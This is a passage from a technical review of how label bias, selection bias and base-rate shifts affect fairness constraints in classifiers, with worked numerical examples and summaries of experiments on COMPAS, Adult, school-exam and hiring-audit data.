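Under uniform noise with η = 1/3, everyone's probability of a positive label is either 1/3 or 2/3, so a threshold of 0.4 gives the same decisions as 0.5. Sharma and Deshpande show that this gap makes exact recovery possible. Equal opportunity on biased data moves each group's threshold on the true probability, and the decisions stay optimal as long as both thresholds remain between η and 1 − η. They also prove that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient.

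If the noise varies from person to person, the same inequalities suffice with η as the maximum noise rate, provided that the optimal classifier still satisfies equal opportunity on the true labels. Equal base rates do not guarantee this. For example, suppose the optimal classifier selects half of each group, and the noise is 10% in Group A and 30% in Group B. Both base rates are then 0.5, but the true positive rates are 0.9 in Group A and 0.7 in Group B.

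Without a gap, recovery is only partial. In the earlier normal-feature example, with means of +1 and −1 and a true base rate of 0.5 in both groups, the optimal error is 15.9%. If two thirds of Group B's positives are missing, unconstrained training raises the true error to 17.6%, and equal opportunity brings it down to 16.4%. The constraint removes about 70% of the added error. The rest remains because the constraint forces both groups to share a threshold on the feature, and the missing positives still raise that threshold.

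Sharma and Deshpande extend recovery to data without a natural gap in two ways. One is to let the classifier abstain. For example, a lender could refer everyone whose probability lies between 0.25 and 0.75 to a loan officer. If the best abstaining classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides, training on the biased data recovers those decisions, provided the same inequalities hold with η = 0.25. Widening the gap allows recovery under more bias but sends more people to the loan officer.

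The other approach is to assume that the best classifier is robust, meaning it stays the best when the probabilities are slightly distorted. The resulting theorem applies to any distribution and any class of models, but only if Group B's positives and negatives enter the data at nearly equal rates. For example, suppose Group B is 20% of the population, nobody is missing from the data, and the robustness parameter, which limits the distortion, is 0.05. The theorem then holds even if up to 25% of the group's positives are relabelled.

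They also consider bias that recurs. In the relabelling example, recovery requires u, the share of positives relabelled as negative, to be below one half. One round of relabelling at 40% is within that limit. If the next dataset inherits those labels and labellers relabel another 40% of the remaining positives, 64% of the original positives are labelled negative and recovery fails.

### How much data recovery takes

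The theorem also assumes unlimited data. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) tests how much data is enough when positives are missing. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues simulated people with three features and a different linear rule for each group. Group B was 20% of the population and η was 0.4, which satisfies the inequalities at every level of bias. They trained a seven-parameter logistic regression with separation as a constraint and measured how often its decisions on unbiased test data agreed with the optimal classifier's.

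| People in the training data | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| 300 | 84% |
| 3,000 | 94% |
| 30,000 | 98% |

With 300 people, agreement in Group B was only about 64% when 90% of its positives were missing. With 3,000, the unconstrained model still did better when 20% or fewer were missing. The constraint helped at almost every level of bias only when the sample reached 30,000. The simulations had high noise, so less data might be enough when labels are cleaner, but Akpinar and colleagues point out that more complex models usually need more.

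The next experiments broke the assumptions one at a time, with 30,000 people in the training data. Removing 99% of Group B regardless of label cut agreement in that group to 69%, probably because so few members remained to learn from. Agreement in Group B also fell when its labels were noisier or cleaner than Group A's. Errors in the features did less harm unless they affected all of Group B. Agreement mostly stayed above 95% when one feature was replaced by zero for part of the group, but fell to 64% when it was replaced for the whole group.

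### Weights as the inverse of a bias

Unlike a fairness constraint, reweighting requires the lender to know how the bias arose, because each set of weights reverses one particular distortion. If positives in Group B enter the data with probability k₁ and everyone else always enters, giving each remaining Group B positive a weight of 1/k₁ restores the true proportions for any distribution of features. The lender can infer k₁ by comparing the groups' odds, but only by assuming that their true base rates are equal.

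Relabelling requires a different correction. With u = 0.4, a true probability of 0.5 appears as 0.3, so the lender should approve anyone in Group B whose recorded probability exceeds 0.3. Matching the groups' odds gives this threshold only if the true base rate is 0.5. If the base rate is 0.2, the lender would approve people in Group B only if their true probability exceeded 0.59. With uniform noise, this error can leave every decision unchanged, because there may be nobody whose true probability lies between 0.5 and 0.59.

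A widely used version by Kamiran and Calders, called reweighing, weights every combination of group and label so that the two become independent while the overall shares stay the same. Favier and colleagues show that this multiplies the odds of a positive label in each group by

P(G | Ỹ=0) / P(G | Ỹ=1)

which exactly reverses a selection bias that left the overall share of positives unchanged. With recorded base rates of 0.5 and 0.3 and groups of equal size, reweighing moves both to 0.4. If the data on Group A were in fact accurate and Group B's positives were missing, both true base rates would be 0.5. Reweighing would then treat the groups alike but approve people only if their true probability exceeded 0.6.

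Jiang and Nachum learn the weights during training. If their biased labeller violates independence, the true odds of a positive label are the recorded odds times an unknown constant c for each group. Weighting the group's recorded positives by c/(1 + c) and its negatives by 1/(1 + c) restores the true odds. With c = 7/3, for instance, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Their algorithm starts with c = 1, trains a classifier, raises c for a group whose selection rate is too low, and repeats.

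With the right constants, training on the weighted data is provably equivalent to training on the true labels with a somewhat different mix of features. This doesn't affect a model flexible enough to learn the true probabilities everywhere, but a simpler model may fit some people less well. For equal opportunity and separation, the weights are only approximate because those constraints depend on the unknown true labels.

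They tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by changing the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". Training on the correct labels gave 97.9% accuracy on the true test labels, and ordinary training on the altered labels gave 88.2%. Their method reached 96.2%, and the best alternative reached 94.1%. Their method worked even though the random errors did not fit its assumptions about the labeller. But they gave the method the correct frequency of "2", and a lender would not know the corresponding figure for creditworthiness.

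### When the true base rates differ

If the optimal classifier selects a share s of a group, its true positive rate there is

(1 − η)s / ( (1 − η)s + η(1 − s) )

With any noise, the optimal classifier's true positive rate rises with s, so it differs between groups with different base rates, and the classifier violates equal opportunity. Akpinar and colleagues simulated a case in which the optimal classifier selected 80% of Group A and 50% of Group B, and 40% of Group B's positives were missing. The constrained model agreed with the optimal classifier on only 42% of Group B, below the 50% expected from random guessing. With no noise, the optimal classifier's true positive rate is 1 in both groups, so different base rates do not rule out recovery.

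A constraint that cannot recover the optimal classifier may still improve on unconstrained training. In the normal-feature example with true base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the lowest possible error is 14.9%. The next table gives the true error when some of Group B's positives are missing.

| Group B's positives in the data | No constraint | Equal opportunity | Reweighting to match Group A's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
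| All | 14.9% | 15.4% | 15.9% |
| 80% | 14.9% | 15.4% | 15.9% |
| One third | 16.1% | 15.6% | 15.9% |

Equal opportunity causes a net loss of accuracy when the bias is mild but improves it when the bias is severe. Reweighting has the same error in every row because it always raises Group B's base rate to 0.5, whether or not the gap in the data is real.

### Weaker assumptions

Some recent work relaxes the assumption that each group needs its own rule. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports an experiment on medical images in which a random 25% of one group's positive cases were mislabelled as negative. The models lost no significant accuracy, when tested on correct labels, on datasets where the images revealed little about the group. The mislabelled group benefited from what the models learned from the other group's correct labels. Accuracy fell more as the groups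 became easier to tell apart, which matches the results of Ceccon and colleagues on flipped labels. A fairness constraint may therefore have little damage to repair when one rule works for both groups and the features barely reveal the group.

Other methods drop the assumption that errors depend only on group and label. *ProbLog4Fairness* lets errors also depend on the features, but the user must specify the mechanism as a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which. *GFLC* (2025) surveys methods for label errors that vary between individuals. One of them, by Tjandra and Wiens, learns the pattern of errors instead of assuming one, using an "alignment set", a small sample with both recorded and true labels.

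## What experiments with unbiased labels show

To test whether a fairness constraint improves true accuracy, researchers need two labels for each person, a biased one for training and an unbiased one for testing. Ordinary datasets contain only the recorded label, so most researchers start with labels they treat as true and add the bias themselves.

### When the trade-off reverses

In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan ran experiments with unbiased labels on two kinds of data. They generated some datasets using a model in which neither the true labels nor the features depend on the group. They also took the COMPAS data, treated its two-year reoffending labels as correct, and changed some of them to create biased labels. Because the groups in COMPAS have different base rates, they made a second version of the test data by removing people until the rates were equal.

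They compared six classifiers:

- an ordinary classifier trained on the biased labels
- an ordinary classifier trained on the true labels, as an ideal
- a random classifier that assigns labels at the rates in the biased data
- logistic regression with Kamiran and Calders's reweighing
- a classifier with a fairness penalty computed on the training data
- a classifier with the same penalty computed on unlabelled people

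The penalty is the squared difference between the two groups' average scores, so it pushes the classifier towards independence. Wick and colleagues measured fairness as the ratio of the groups' selection rates, where 1 means equal rates. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate and the positive predictive value, and averaged it over both labels. They repeated each experiment on ten datasets or ten random splits.

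The fair classifiers sometimes scored worse than the ordinary one on the biased labels, which is the usual trade-off, but they scored better on the true labels, and their advantage grew with the amount of label bias. When Wick and colleagues varied only the strength of the fairness constraint on COMPAS with equal base rates, stronger constraints lowered accuracy on the biased labels and raised it on the true ones.

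The ordinary classifier could also look good when measured against the biased labels. Its score on these labels fell as label bias grew, but then rose again. Favier and colleagues explain that under extreme bias the recorded label depends almost entirely on the group, which makes it easy to predict.

When Wick and colleagues kept the unequal base rates in COMPAS, the fairness constraint reduced accuracy even on the true labels when label bias was low. It improved accuracy only once there was enough label bias.

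The earlier example with a normally distributed feature shows the same pattern. Suppose the two groups are the same size and the records list some of Group B's positives as negative. The table gives the true error of the classifiers that best fit the recorded labels, with and without a requirement of equal selection rates.

| Group B's positives relabelled | True base rates 0.5 and 0.5: no constraint | Equal selection rates | True base rates 0.5 and 0.3: no constraint | Equal selection rates |
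|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 15.9% | 14.9% | 17.7% |
| 20% | 16.3% | 16.0% | 15.2% | 17.7% |
| 40% | 19.4% | 16.6% | 17.2% | 17.9% |
| 50% | 32.9% | 17.3% | 22.9% | 18.2% |

If the true base rates are equal, the constraint helps at every level of bias. If they differ by 0.2, the constraint still does slightly more harm than good when the records miss 40% of Group B's positives. When they miss 50%, the unconstrained classifier rejects all of Group B, and the constraint prevents a much larger error.

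### Selection bias and unlabelled data

In a second experiment, Wick and colleagues kept label bias at 20% and added selection bias by making positives in the protected group rarer in the training data. The test and unlabelled data had no selection bias.

The ordinary classifier learned the false link between group and label and selected too few people from the protected group. The classifiers trained with reweighing or with the penalty on the training data overcompensated and selected too few people from the other group. All three lost accuracy as selection bias increased, whether Wick and colleagues scored them on the true or the biased labels. Only the classifier with the penalty on unlabelled people kept its selection rates nearly equal at every level of selection bias.

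Favier and colleagues' theorems on selection bias explain why the penalty overshoots when it is computed on the training data. Even a fair model shows a disparity on a sample with selection bias, so a penalty that pushes the disparity to zero overcorrects. Computing the penalty on unlabelled data from the real population avoids this problem.

The method therefore depends on having data on such people. A reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) called this a critical limitation in a review published by NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Whether it is critical depends on how people were selected. A lender that lacks labels for rejected applicants usually still has their application forms, so it could compute the penalty on everyone who applied. This isn't possible with police records, because they contain no features for people the police never stopped.

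### Does the experiment assume its conclusion?

In the simulated data, the true labels are independent of the group by construction, so it may seem unsurprising that pushing a classifier's predictions towards independence from the group brings them closer to the true labels.

The row of the table with 40% relabelling shows how much the result depends on this assumption. With true base rates of 0.5 in both groups, requiring equal selection rates reduces the true error from 19.4% to 16.6% but raises the error measured on the recorded labels from 20.9% to 22.1%. If the recorded labels were accurate, the last two figures would be the true errors, and the constraint would make the classifier less accurate. An analyst would see the same data in both cases, so a simulation that assumes one of them cannot show which applies to a real dataset.

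Wick and colleagues anticipated the objection and conceded that their idea "even appears to beg the question". They replied that a fair classifier need not be accurate, since a random one is fair too. Their assumption allows fairness to improve accuracy but does not guarantee it. They are correct, as one of the earlier recovery examples shows. The optimal classifier in that example satisfies equal opportunity, yet imposing equal opportunity on the biased data makes the lender reject everyone. Wick and colleagues also say that their conclusions should be rejected for any dataset where the assumptions fail.

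A second reviewer thought the paper might be attacking a straw man. In the reviewer's view, most researchers already understood that a perfect classifier faces no conflict with fairness if the available labels are correct, and that if the labels are biased, fairness conflicts only with accuracy on the wrong labels. (Independence is an exception to the first point when base rates differ.) After the authors responded, the reviewer accepted that confusion about label bias might be more common than they had thought, and changed the paper's score. The NeurIPS meta-review accepted the paper for its ideas but criticised its technical contribution and experiments.

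Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, argue that research assuming a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is itself circular. If past unfairness shaped the labels, they argue, then accuracy on those labels partly measures agreement with that unfairness. The trade-off is then between fairness and unfairness, which they call "tautological". They say such research usually ignores this problem, and name Wick and colleagues as a notable exception.

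Both criticisms are reasonable, because each side has to assume something about the true labels. The direction of Wick and colleagues' main result follows largely from their assumption. Their more informative results are those that the assumption did not determine, such as the failure of two fair methods under selection bias and the amount of label bias needed before a constraint helped on the unequal COMPAS data.

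### Equal base rates without identical groups

In Wick and colleagues' simulation, the groups were alike in both features and labels. Favier and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups that had equal base rates but could differ in their features. They drew each person's group and label independently, then drew each feature separately from a distribution that depended on both, so the same features could correspond to different labels in the two groups. They added increasing amounts of label bias or selection bias, trained five methods on the biased data and tested them on the original data, with ten repetitions.

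| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | no fairness intervention | served as the baseline |
| Adversarial debiasing | penalises predictions that reveal the group | best under label bias, but unfair to one group under selection bias |
| Learned fair representations | transforms the features to hide the group | similar pattern but weaker, with poor performance under both biases |
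| Disparate impact remover | adjusts each feature separately to make the groups alike | less affected by increasing bias than the others |
| Reweighing, then a random forest | weights each combination of group and label | worse than expected under selection bias |

The result for adversarial debiasing agrees with the theory, since the method minimises disparity in the model's output on the training data. The disparate impact remover may have had an unfair advantage because, as Favier and colleagues point out, it adjusts features one at a time, and they had generated the features the same way.

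Reweighing performed poorly, even though its weights exactly reverse one form of selection bias and it should have done well against that bias. Favier and colleagues have no theoretical explanation, but suggest that random forests may respond less to weights than other models do.

Wick and colleagues used logistic regression and also found reweighing disappointing under selection bias. But their training data contained label bias as well, which reweighing does not reverse, so the result does not isolate how well reweighing handles selection bias. Favier and colleagues nevertheless read the earlier curves as confirming that reweighing deals with selection bias but not label bias. That reading is hard to reconcile with Wick and colleagues' own account, in which reweighing overcompensated. Neither experiment shows reweighing achieving in practice what the algebra implies it should.

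Features in real data are rarely as simple as those in a simulation, so Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *Influence of Label and Selection Bias on Fairness Interventions*, added controlled bias to real datasets that initially showed little discrimination. They found that how well an intervention works depends on the type of bias and on other characteristics of the dataset. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) extended the approach to several subtypes of selection bias.

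### Exam results and guesses about them

In all these experiments, a formula decided which labels to change. Lenders (2024) objects in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* that real prejudice also depends on a person's other characteristics. Researchers who simulate data may also build their method's assumptions into the data, which makes the method look better than it is.

For *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023), Lenders and Calders collected biased labels from people. They started with an existing dataset of 856 secondary-school students, which records their habits, family circumstances and exam grades. The true label is whether the student passed the third exam of a course. In *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (2022), they argue that this label is fair because every student had the chance to take the exam, whereas a rejected job applicant never gets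 to show how they would have performed.

To obtain the biased labels, the researchers asked volunteers to judge students they had never met. Each volunteer saw eight profiles, ranked the students and predicted their grades. Each profile listed eight facts, such as study time and alcohol consumption, along with a name that revealed the student's sex. Some volunteers first saw information suggesting that boys do worse at school. In a pilot study, people had given some profiles lower grades when the name was a boy's.

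The experiments use labels based on the rankings. The two lowest-ranked students in each set of eight received a "fail" and the two highest a "pass", while the other four kept their actual result. The counts below come from Lenders.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 428 | 428 |
| Passed the exam | 361 (84%) | 346 (81%) |
| Labelled as passing | 324 (76%) | 248 (58%) |
| Passed but labelled as failing | 54 | 105 |
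| Failed but labelled as passing | 17 | 7 |

The volunteers' judgements widened the gap between girls and boys from 3.5 to almost 18 percentage points. In the label-bias model, u is 0.15 for girls and 0.30 for boys, and v is 0.25 for girls and 0.09 for boys. Both differences favour girls.

The errors also depend strongly on the features, which violates the model's assumptions. Among students who studied for less than two hours, the biased labels wrongly fail 36% of the boys and 32% of the girls. Among the other students, they wrongly fail 16% of the boys and 8% of the girls. Much of the bias against boys arises because the volunteers underestimated both boys and girls who studied so little, and twice as many boys as girls reported doing so.

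Lenders and Calders trained four fairness interventions on the biased labels, using up to three types of classifier and tenfold cross-validation. They measured accuracy and the difference between boys' and girls' predicted pass rates.

- **Massaging** changes some training labels until the groups have equal pass rates. It reduced the gap between boys and girls but lowered accuracy on the actual exam results.
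- **Exponentiated gradient reduction** repeatedly retrains a classifier with different penalties for errors until it meets the constraint. It had the same effect as massaging, and its success depended on the classifier.
- **Situation testing** compares each person with similar people in the other group to find labels that look discriminatory. It gave good results when combined with logistic regression.
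- **Meta-fair learning** maximises accuracy under a fairness constraint. Its accuracy was acceptable, but a large gap remained.

Massaging and the reduction method had looked effective when evaluated on the biased labels. Lenders calls their effect window dressing because they made the pass rates more equal without giving the additional passes to the boys who deserved them. Independence does not constrain which members of a group receive positive decisions. That depends on the ranking within the group, which the volunteers' stereotypes about study time and alcohol had also distorted.

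### The same students in a larger benchmark

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, tested ten methods, including exponentiated gradient reduction, on the same students. They trained a small neural network on the biased labels and varied the strength of each fairness intervention. They used sex and parents' education as the sensitive attributes and averaged the results over five random splits.

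On the biased labels, they found the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy. On the exam results, the two increased together, as in Wick and colleagues' simulations. The ranking of the methods also reversed, and those with the better trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the exam results. This is probably because a method can keep its accuracy on biased labels by reproducing more of the labels' errors.

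The benchmark supports Lenders and Calders' warning about choosing methods by their performance on biased labels. But the two teams disagree about whether fairness interventions improved true accuracy on this dataset. This could be because they used different classifiers or because Defrance and colleagues also considered parents' education. The dataset is also small. An accuracy of 80% measured on all 856 students would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, and the error would be larger on a test set, which contains only some of them. The reversal of the ranking is therefore stronger evidence that biased labels can mislead than that any particular method is best.

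### Evidence from a hiring audit

An audit study measures discrimination by sending employers fictitious applications and varying one characteristic at random. In a study of age discrimination published in 2019, Neumark, Burn and Button sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged 29 to 31, but 14% of those aged 49 to 51 or 64 to 66. Because the résumés were otherwise comparable, the callback rates should have been equal without discrimination, so the equal-base-rates assumption follows from the design of the experiment.

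Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) used these data in *The Illusion of Fairness* to test a common remedy, resampling the training data until both groups have the same base rate. They randomly deleted older applicants without a callback until the callback rates matched, then trained a random forest and a neural network. Each classifier selected the 16% of test applicants with the highest scores. They then subtracted the false positive rate of older applicants from that of younger applicants, so a positive number means that the classifier favours the young.

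The audit shows the size of the callback gap, but not which individual decisions were discriminatory. To estimate which ones were, Sariola and colleagues used a random forest to predict each applicant's chance of a callback in their actual age group and in the other one. The difference between the two predictions estimates how much being young helps that applicant. They then removed callbacks from the younger applicants whom age seemed to have helped most and gave the same number to older applicants, until the callback rates were equal. On the full dataset, this takes about 408 changes in each group, or 2% of all labels.

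The results for the random forest were:

| Training data | Test labels | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.8 points |
| Resampled | Original | −3.1 points |
| Resampled | Repaired | 4.2 points |
| Repaired | Repaired | 1.7 points |

On the original labels, resampling appeared to remove the discrimination and even to favour older applicants slightly. On the repaired labels, the resampled classifier still favoured younger applicants. The gap for the neural network was 9.5 points, the source of the paper's headline figure of about 10. Repairing the training labels as well reduced the random forest's gap by 60% and lowered its area under the ROC curve by about one percentage point.

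Resampling fails here because it changes how many older applicants in the training data have a callback but doesn't correct any applicant's label. If an employer rejected an older applicant because of age and that applicant remains in the data, the rejection still counts as correct.

When Sariola and colleagues doubled the discrimination in the data, the random forest's gap after resampling was −3.8 points on the original labels and 13.3 on the repaired ones. They also added selection bias by making Spanish, a skill employers value, more common among younger applicants. In the most extreme case, 90% of younger and 10% of older applicants listed it. The neural network then appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points on the original labels and younger applicants by 27 on the repaired ones.

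Several details make the size of these gaps uncertain:

- Changing 408 labels in each group can raise the gap for a fixed set of decisions by at most about 5.5 points. The random forest's gap rose by 7.3 points, so something other than the relabelling must have contributed.
- The reasoning behind the repair implies giving callbacks to the older applicants whom age harmed most. The preprint's pseudocode instead picks those with the smallest estimated effect.
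- The classifier trained on repaired labels had an advantage, because the same procedure produced the labels that Sariola and colleagues used to test it.
- The classifiers predicted callbacks only slightly better than chance. Without any intervention, the area under the ROC curve was 0.58 for the random forest and 0.59 for the neural network, where 0.5 is chance.

The audit is strong evidence that employers discriminated, and the argument about resampling does not depend on the exact figures. But the 10-point figure comes from one type of model and one way of estimating which labels were wrong.

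### What "unbiased" means in each experiment

These experiments all compare biased labels with unbiased ones, but they obtain the unbiased labels in different ways.

| Experiment | Unbiased label | True base rates | Origin of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wick and colleagues, simulation | drawn from a model | equal by construction | random changes to labels and sampling |
| Wick and colleagues, COMPAS | recorded reoffending, assumed correct | unequal, or equalised by removing people | random changes to labels |
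| Favier and colleagues | drawn from a model | equal by construction | random changes to labels or sampling |
| School data | actual exam result | 84% and 81% | volunteers' judgements |
| Hiring audit | callback after estimated corrections | equal by experimental design | employers' decisions |

Wick and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming the COMPAS label is unbiased. Their experiment therefore measures how well a method removes the bias they added, not any bias already in the arrests.

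The school data come closest to an observed true label, because the exams were marked independently of the volunteers' later guesses. But an exam result is unbiased only as a record of performance. Lenders warns that the students may have had unequal family support or access to tutors, and that researchers cannot use the dataset to test whether a method compensates for this. Defrance and colleagues call the results "less biased" for a similar reason.

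The design of the hiring audit establishes that the two age groups should have equal callback rates, but not what the shared rate should be. Sariola and colleagues repair the labels by moving callbacks from younger applicants to older ones, which brings both rates to 15.6%. Adding about 1,190 callbacks for older applicants and leaving those for younger applicants unchanged would also equalise the rates, at 18.7%. Both sets of labels remove the gap between the age groups, but they differ for hundreds of applicants, so which of a classifier's decisions count as mistakes depends on which set is used.

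## When the link between group and label changes after training

Classifiers are often used on populations that differ from their training data. In the Adult data from 1994, the share of people with high incomes was about 20 percentage points higher among men than among women. In a similar dataset from the 2010s, the gap was 14.7 points. Roh and colleagues use the term "correlation shift" for a difference in the group–label correlation between training and use. *Face4FairShifts* (2025), an image benchmark for fairness research, contains substantial correlation shifts between its four visual domains.

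### Why a fair classifier can become unfair and inaccurate

In a toy example by Roh and colleagues, positive labels are more common in Group 2 than in Group 1 in the training data, so a classifier with equal selection rates must get some labels wrong. After deployment, positive labels are equally common in both groups, so a classifier could be accurate and select both groups at the same rate. But the trained classifier still makes mistakes, and its selection rates now differ between the groups.

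The normal-feature example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two groups have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and a lender trains the most accurate classifier that selects both groups at the same rate. The lender then keeps the classifier's thresholds while the base rates change.

| Base rates in use | Selection rates, A / B | Error | Lowest error with equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
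| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.44 / 0.31 | 19.0% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 and 0.3 (as in training) | 0.38 / 0.38 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.32 / 0.45 | 16.3% | 15.4% |

When the gap disappears, the lender still uses the lower threshold for Group B that was set to compensate for it, and so selects Group B too often. When the gap doubles, the same thresholds don't compensate enough. The error then falls below the minimum possible with equal selection rates, but only because the rates are no longer equal.

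Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, assume that base rates change after training but that the distribution of features for each combination of group and label does not. As under selection bias, separation and equal opportunity then carry over from training, but independence and predictive parity can fail.

When a group's base rate changes by Δp, its selection rate changes by Δp · (TPR − FPR). Independence survives only if this change in selection rate is the same in both groups. A remark in the paper suggests that proportional changes in the base rates also preserve independence, but this does not follow from its theorem. In the example, lowering both base rates by a fifth would create a gap of 0.02 between the groups' selection rates.

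Changes in group size alone do not affect these criteria, because every rate within a group stays the same even though the correlation changes. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, use this to redefine independence as the condition that a classifier's overall selection rate does not depend on the sizes of the groups. If a classifier selects 80% of one group and 40% of the other, its overall rate can be anywhere between those figures, depending on the group sizes. A correlation shift therefore threatens fairness mainly when it reflects a change in the base rates.

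### Resampling before fair training

Roh and colleagues propose adjusting the training data to the new base-rate gap before applying a fairness constraint.

**Estimating the gap.** The lender records the group and label, but not the features, of a sample of current applicants, and subtracts one group's share of positives from the other's. Roh and colleagues prove that this estimate is within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ if each group contributes at least

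2 · ln(4/δ) / ε²

people. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, that is about 880 people per group. The formula is cautious, and the usual normal approximation gives about 190.

**Choosing new shares.** Group and label divide the data into four cells. The goal is to find the new cell shares w′ that differ least from the original shares w, measured by the sum of (w′ − w)² over the cells. The new shares must produce a gap within the estimated range, and the overall shares of positives and of each group may change by at most a set tolerance, which was 0.1 in the experiments. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so Roh and colleagues solve a simpler convex version.

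As an illustration, suppose the gap between the loan applicants falls from 0.2 to 0.1. If the group sizes and the overall share of positives have to stay the same, only one set of shares is possible:

| | A, positive | A, negative | B, positive | B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training share | 25% | 25% | 15% | 35% |
| New share | 22.5% | 27.5% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Weight per person | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 0.93 |

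**Resampling and training.** The lender draws a new dataset in which each person's chance of selection is proportional to their weight, then runs an ordinary fair training algorithm on it. Kamiran and Calders's Reweighing method also changes the four shares, but its target is always a gap of zero, whatever the gap is when the classifier is used.

Roh and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression on 2,000 synthetic records, 5,278 records from COMPAS and 43,131 from Adult. In the real data, the group was gender. They compared the method with training without a constraint, with three fair training algorithms, and with the same algorithms after reweighing. In these tests, the gap in the test data was half the training gap, and the method was given its exact value. In a fourth test, they trained on Adult and tested on the newer income data, estimating the gap from 1,000 people.

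The results below are for FairBatch, an algorithm that changes how often each group appears in the training batches. Disparity is the largest difference between any group's selection rate and the overall rate.

| Test data | Accuracy, FairBatch alone | Accuracy, resampling first | Disparity, FairBatch alone | Disparity, resampling first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82.1% | 83.6% | 0.048 | 0.003 |
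| COMPAS | 64.7% | 64.8% | 0.038 | 0.027 |
| Adult | 82.5% | 82.4% | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| Newer income data | 64.3% | 69.4% | 0.128 | 0.068 |

Resampling reduced disparity in all four tests, although the improvement on COMPAS was smaller than the variation between FairBatch runs. Reweighing before FairBatch gave higher disparity than FairBatch alone on the first three datasets. FairBatch trained directly on the newer income data reached 70.4% accuracy on it, with a disparity of 0.044, so resampling closed most of the accuracy gap.

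It is less clear how the method used its estimate in the fourth test. The estimated gap was 0.140, close to the true 0.147. But with 1,000 people split evenly between two groups, the formula gives a 90% range of about 0.02 to 0.26, which includes the gap of 0.20 in the training data. The original shares would already satisfy such a wide constraint, so the gain suggests that the algorithm used a narrower range or the point estimate.

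Moderate errors in the estimate did little harm. On synthetic data where the new gap was 60% of the training gap, Roh and colleagues gave the method estimates from 10% to 70%. Accuracy improved with every estimate, and fairness improved when the estimate was above 30%. When the gap in use was larger than in training, resampling still made the classifier fair but reduced its accuracy somewhat.

A lender may have to wait years to learn whether current applicants repay. Under Asiaee and Aryan's assumption, the true and false positive rates stay the same, so a group's selection rate depends only on its base rate. The lender can therefore estimate the new base rates without labels. If the training data give a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, and the classifier now approves 44% of Group B, the group's base rate must be 0.4. Asiaee and Aryan use related methods to estimate the base rates, correct each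 person's probability, and choose thresholds that equalise selection rates.

On Adult data resampled to have new base rates of 0.20 and 0.25, the method reduced the gap in selection rates from 0.149 to 0.004 and accuracy from 85.5% to 85.0%. With base rates of 0.15 and 0.40, the gap fell from 0.189 to 0.013 and accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. Correcting the probabilities may matter less for fairness than choosing thresholds on current applicants. On synthetic data, thresholds on the uncorrected scores left a gap of 0.023, compared with 0.020 for the full method.

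### When a constraint helps under a subpopulation shift

Resampling needs some information about the new population. Maity and colleagues ask when a fairness constraint alone is enough. They study subpopulation shifts, in which the sizes of the groups or cells change but any model's average loss within each one stays the same.

Under separation, the overall error is π · (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) · FPR, which depends on the overall share of positives, π, but not on the base-rate gap. So as long as π stays the same, changing the gap does not change how classifiers that satisfy separation rank by error. If the best classifier for the new population satisfies separation, training on the old data with that constraint will find it.

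In the normal-feature example, suppose the two groups' base rates change from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.4. A classifier that satisfies separation has an error of 15.4% both before and after the change, while the unconstrained classifier's error rises from 14.9% to 15.9%. The constraint therefore raises the error by half a percentage point on the training population and lowers it by half a point on the new one.

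Maity and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. They divided the COMPAS defendants into four groups by sex and race, then built a target population in which the groups were the same size and the overall share of each label was unchanged. They did the same with Adult. The table gives average accuracy over 100 random splits.

| Data | Original population, no constraint / separation | Target population, no constraint / separation |
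|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 66.8% / 66.0% | 63.4% / 65.2% |
| Adult | 84.7% / 84.3% | 84.8% / 85.2% |

The paper's general theorem also covers changes in π. It splits the shift into two parts. One part moves people between groups without changing their labels, and the constraint cancels it, however large it is. The constraint does not correct the other part, which must be small enough that it would not, by itself, change which classifier is best.

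A constraint can do harm if the best classifier for the new population violates it. In the earlier example of equal total error rates, the constraint improved overall accuracy only if Group A made up less than 40% of the real population. If Group B is only modestly underrepresented in training, the constraint may therefore not be justified, because the loss of accuracy it usually causes outweighs the benefit.

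### Base rates that respond to the classifier

Decisions based on a classifier's predictions can also change the outcomes it was trained to predict. If patients with a high risk score receive extra care, for example, some will avoid the illness the score predicted. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that such a classifier can satisfy a criterion in training and violate it in use, even in the same population. Separation itself can fail, because the relation between features and outcomes changes. The paper therefore favours criteria based on counterfactual outcomes, such as whether a patient would have become ill without the extra care.

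Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model a different response, in which people choose their own true label because they know how the classifier works. A positive label means complying with a rule, such as filing an honest tax return. Complying costs each person some amount c, which is negative for people who prefer to comply anyway. A positive decision is worth r, which Penn and Patty call the stakes. A person who complies receives that decision with probability TPR, and a person who does not receives it with probability FPR. Complying is therefore worthwhile if

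c ≤ r · (TPR − FPR)

If H(c) is the share of a group whose cost is at most c, the group's base rate is

p = H( r · (TPR − FPR) )

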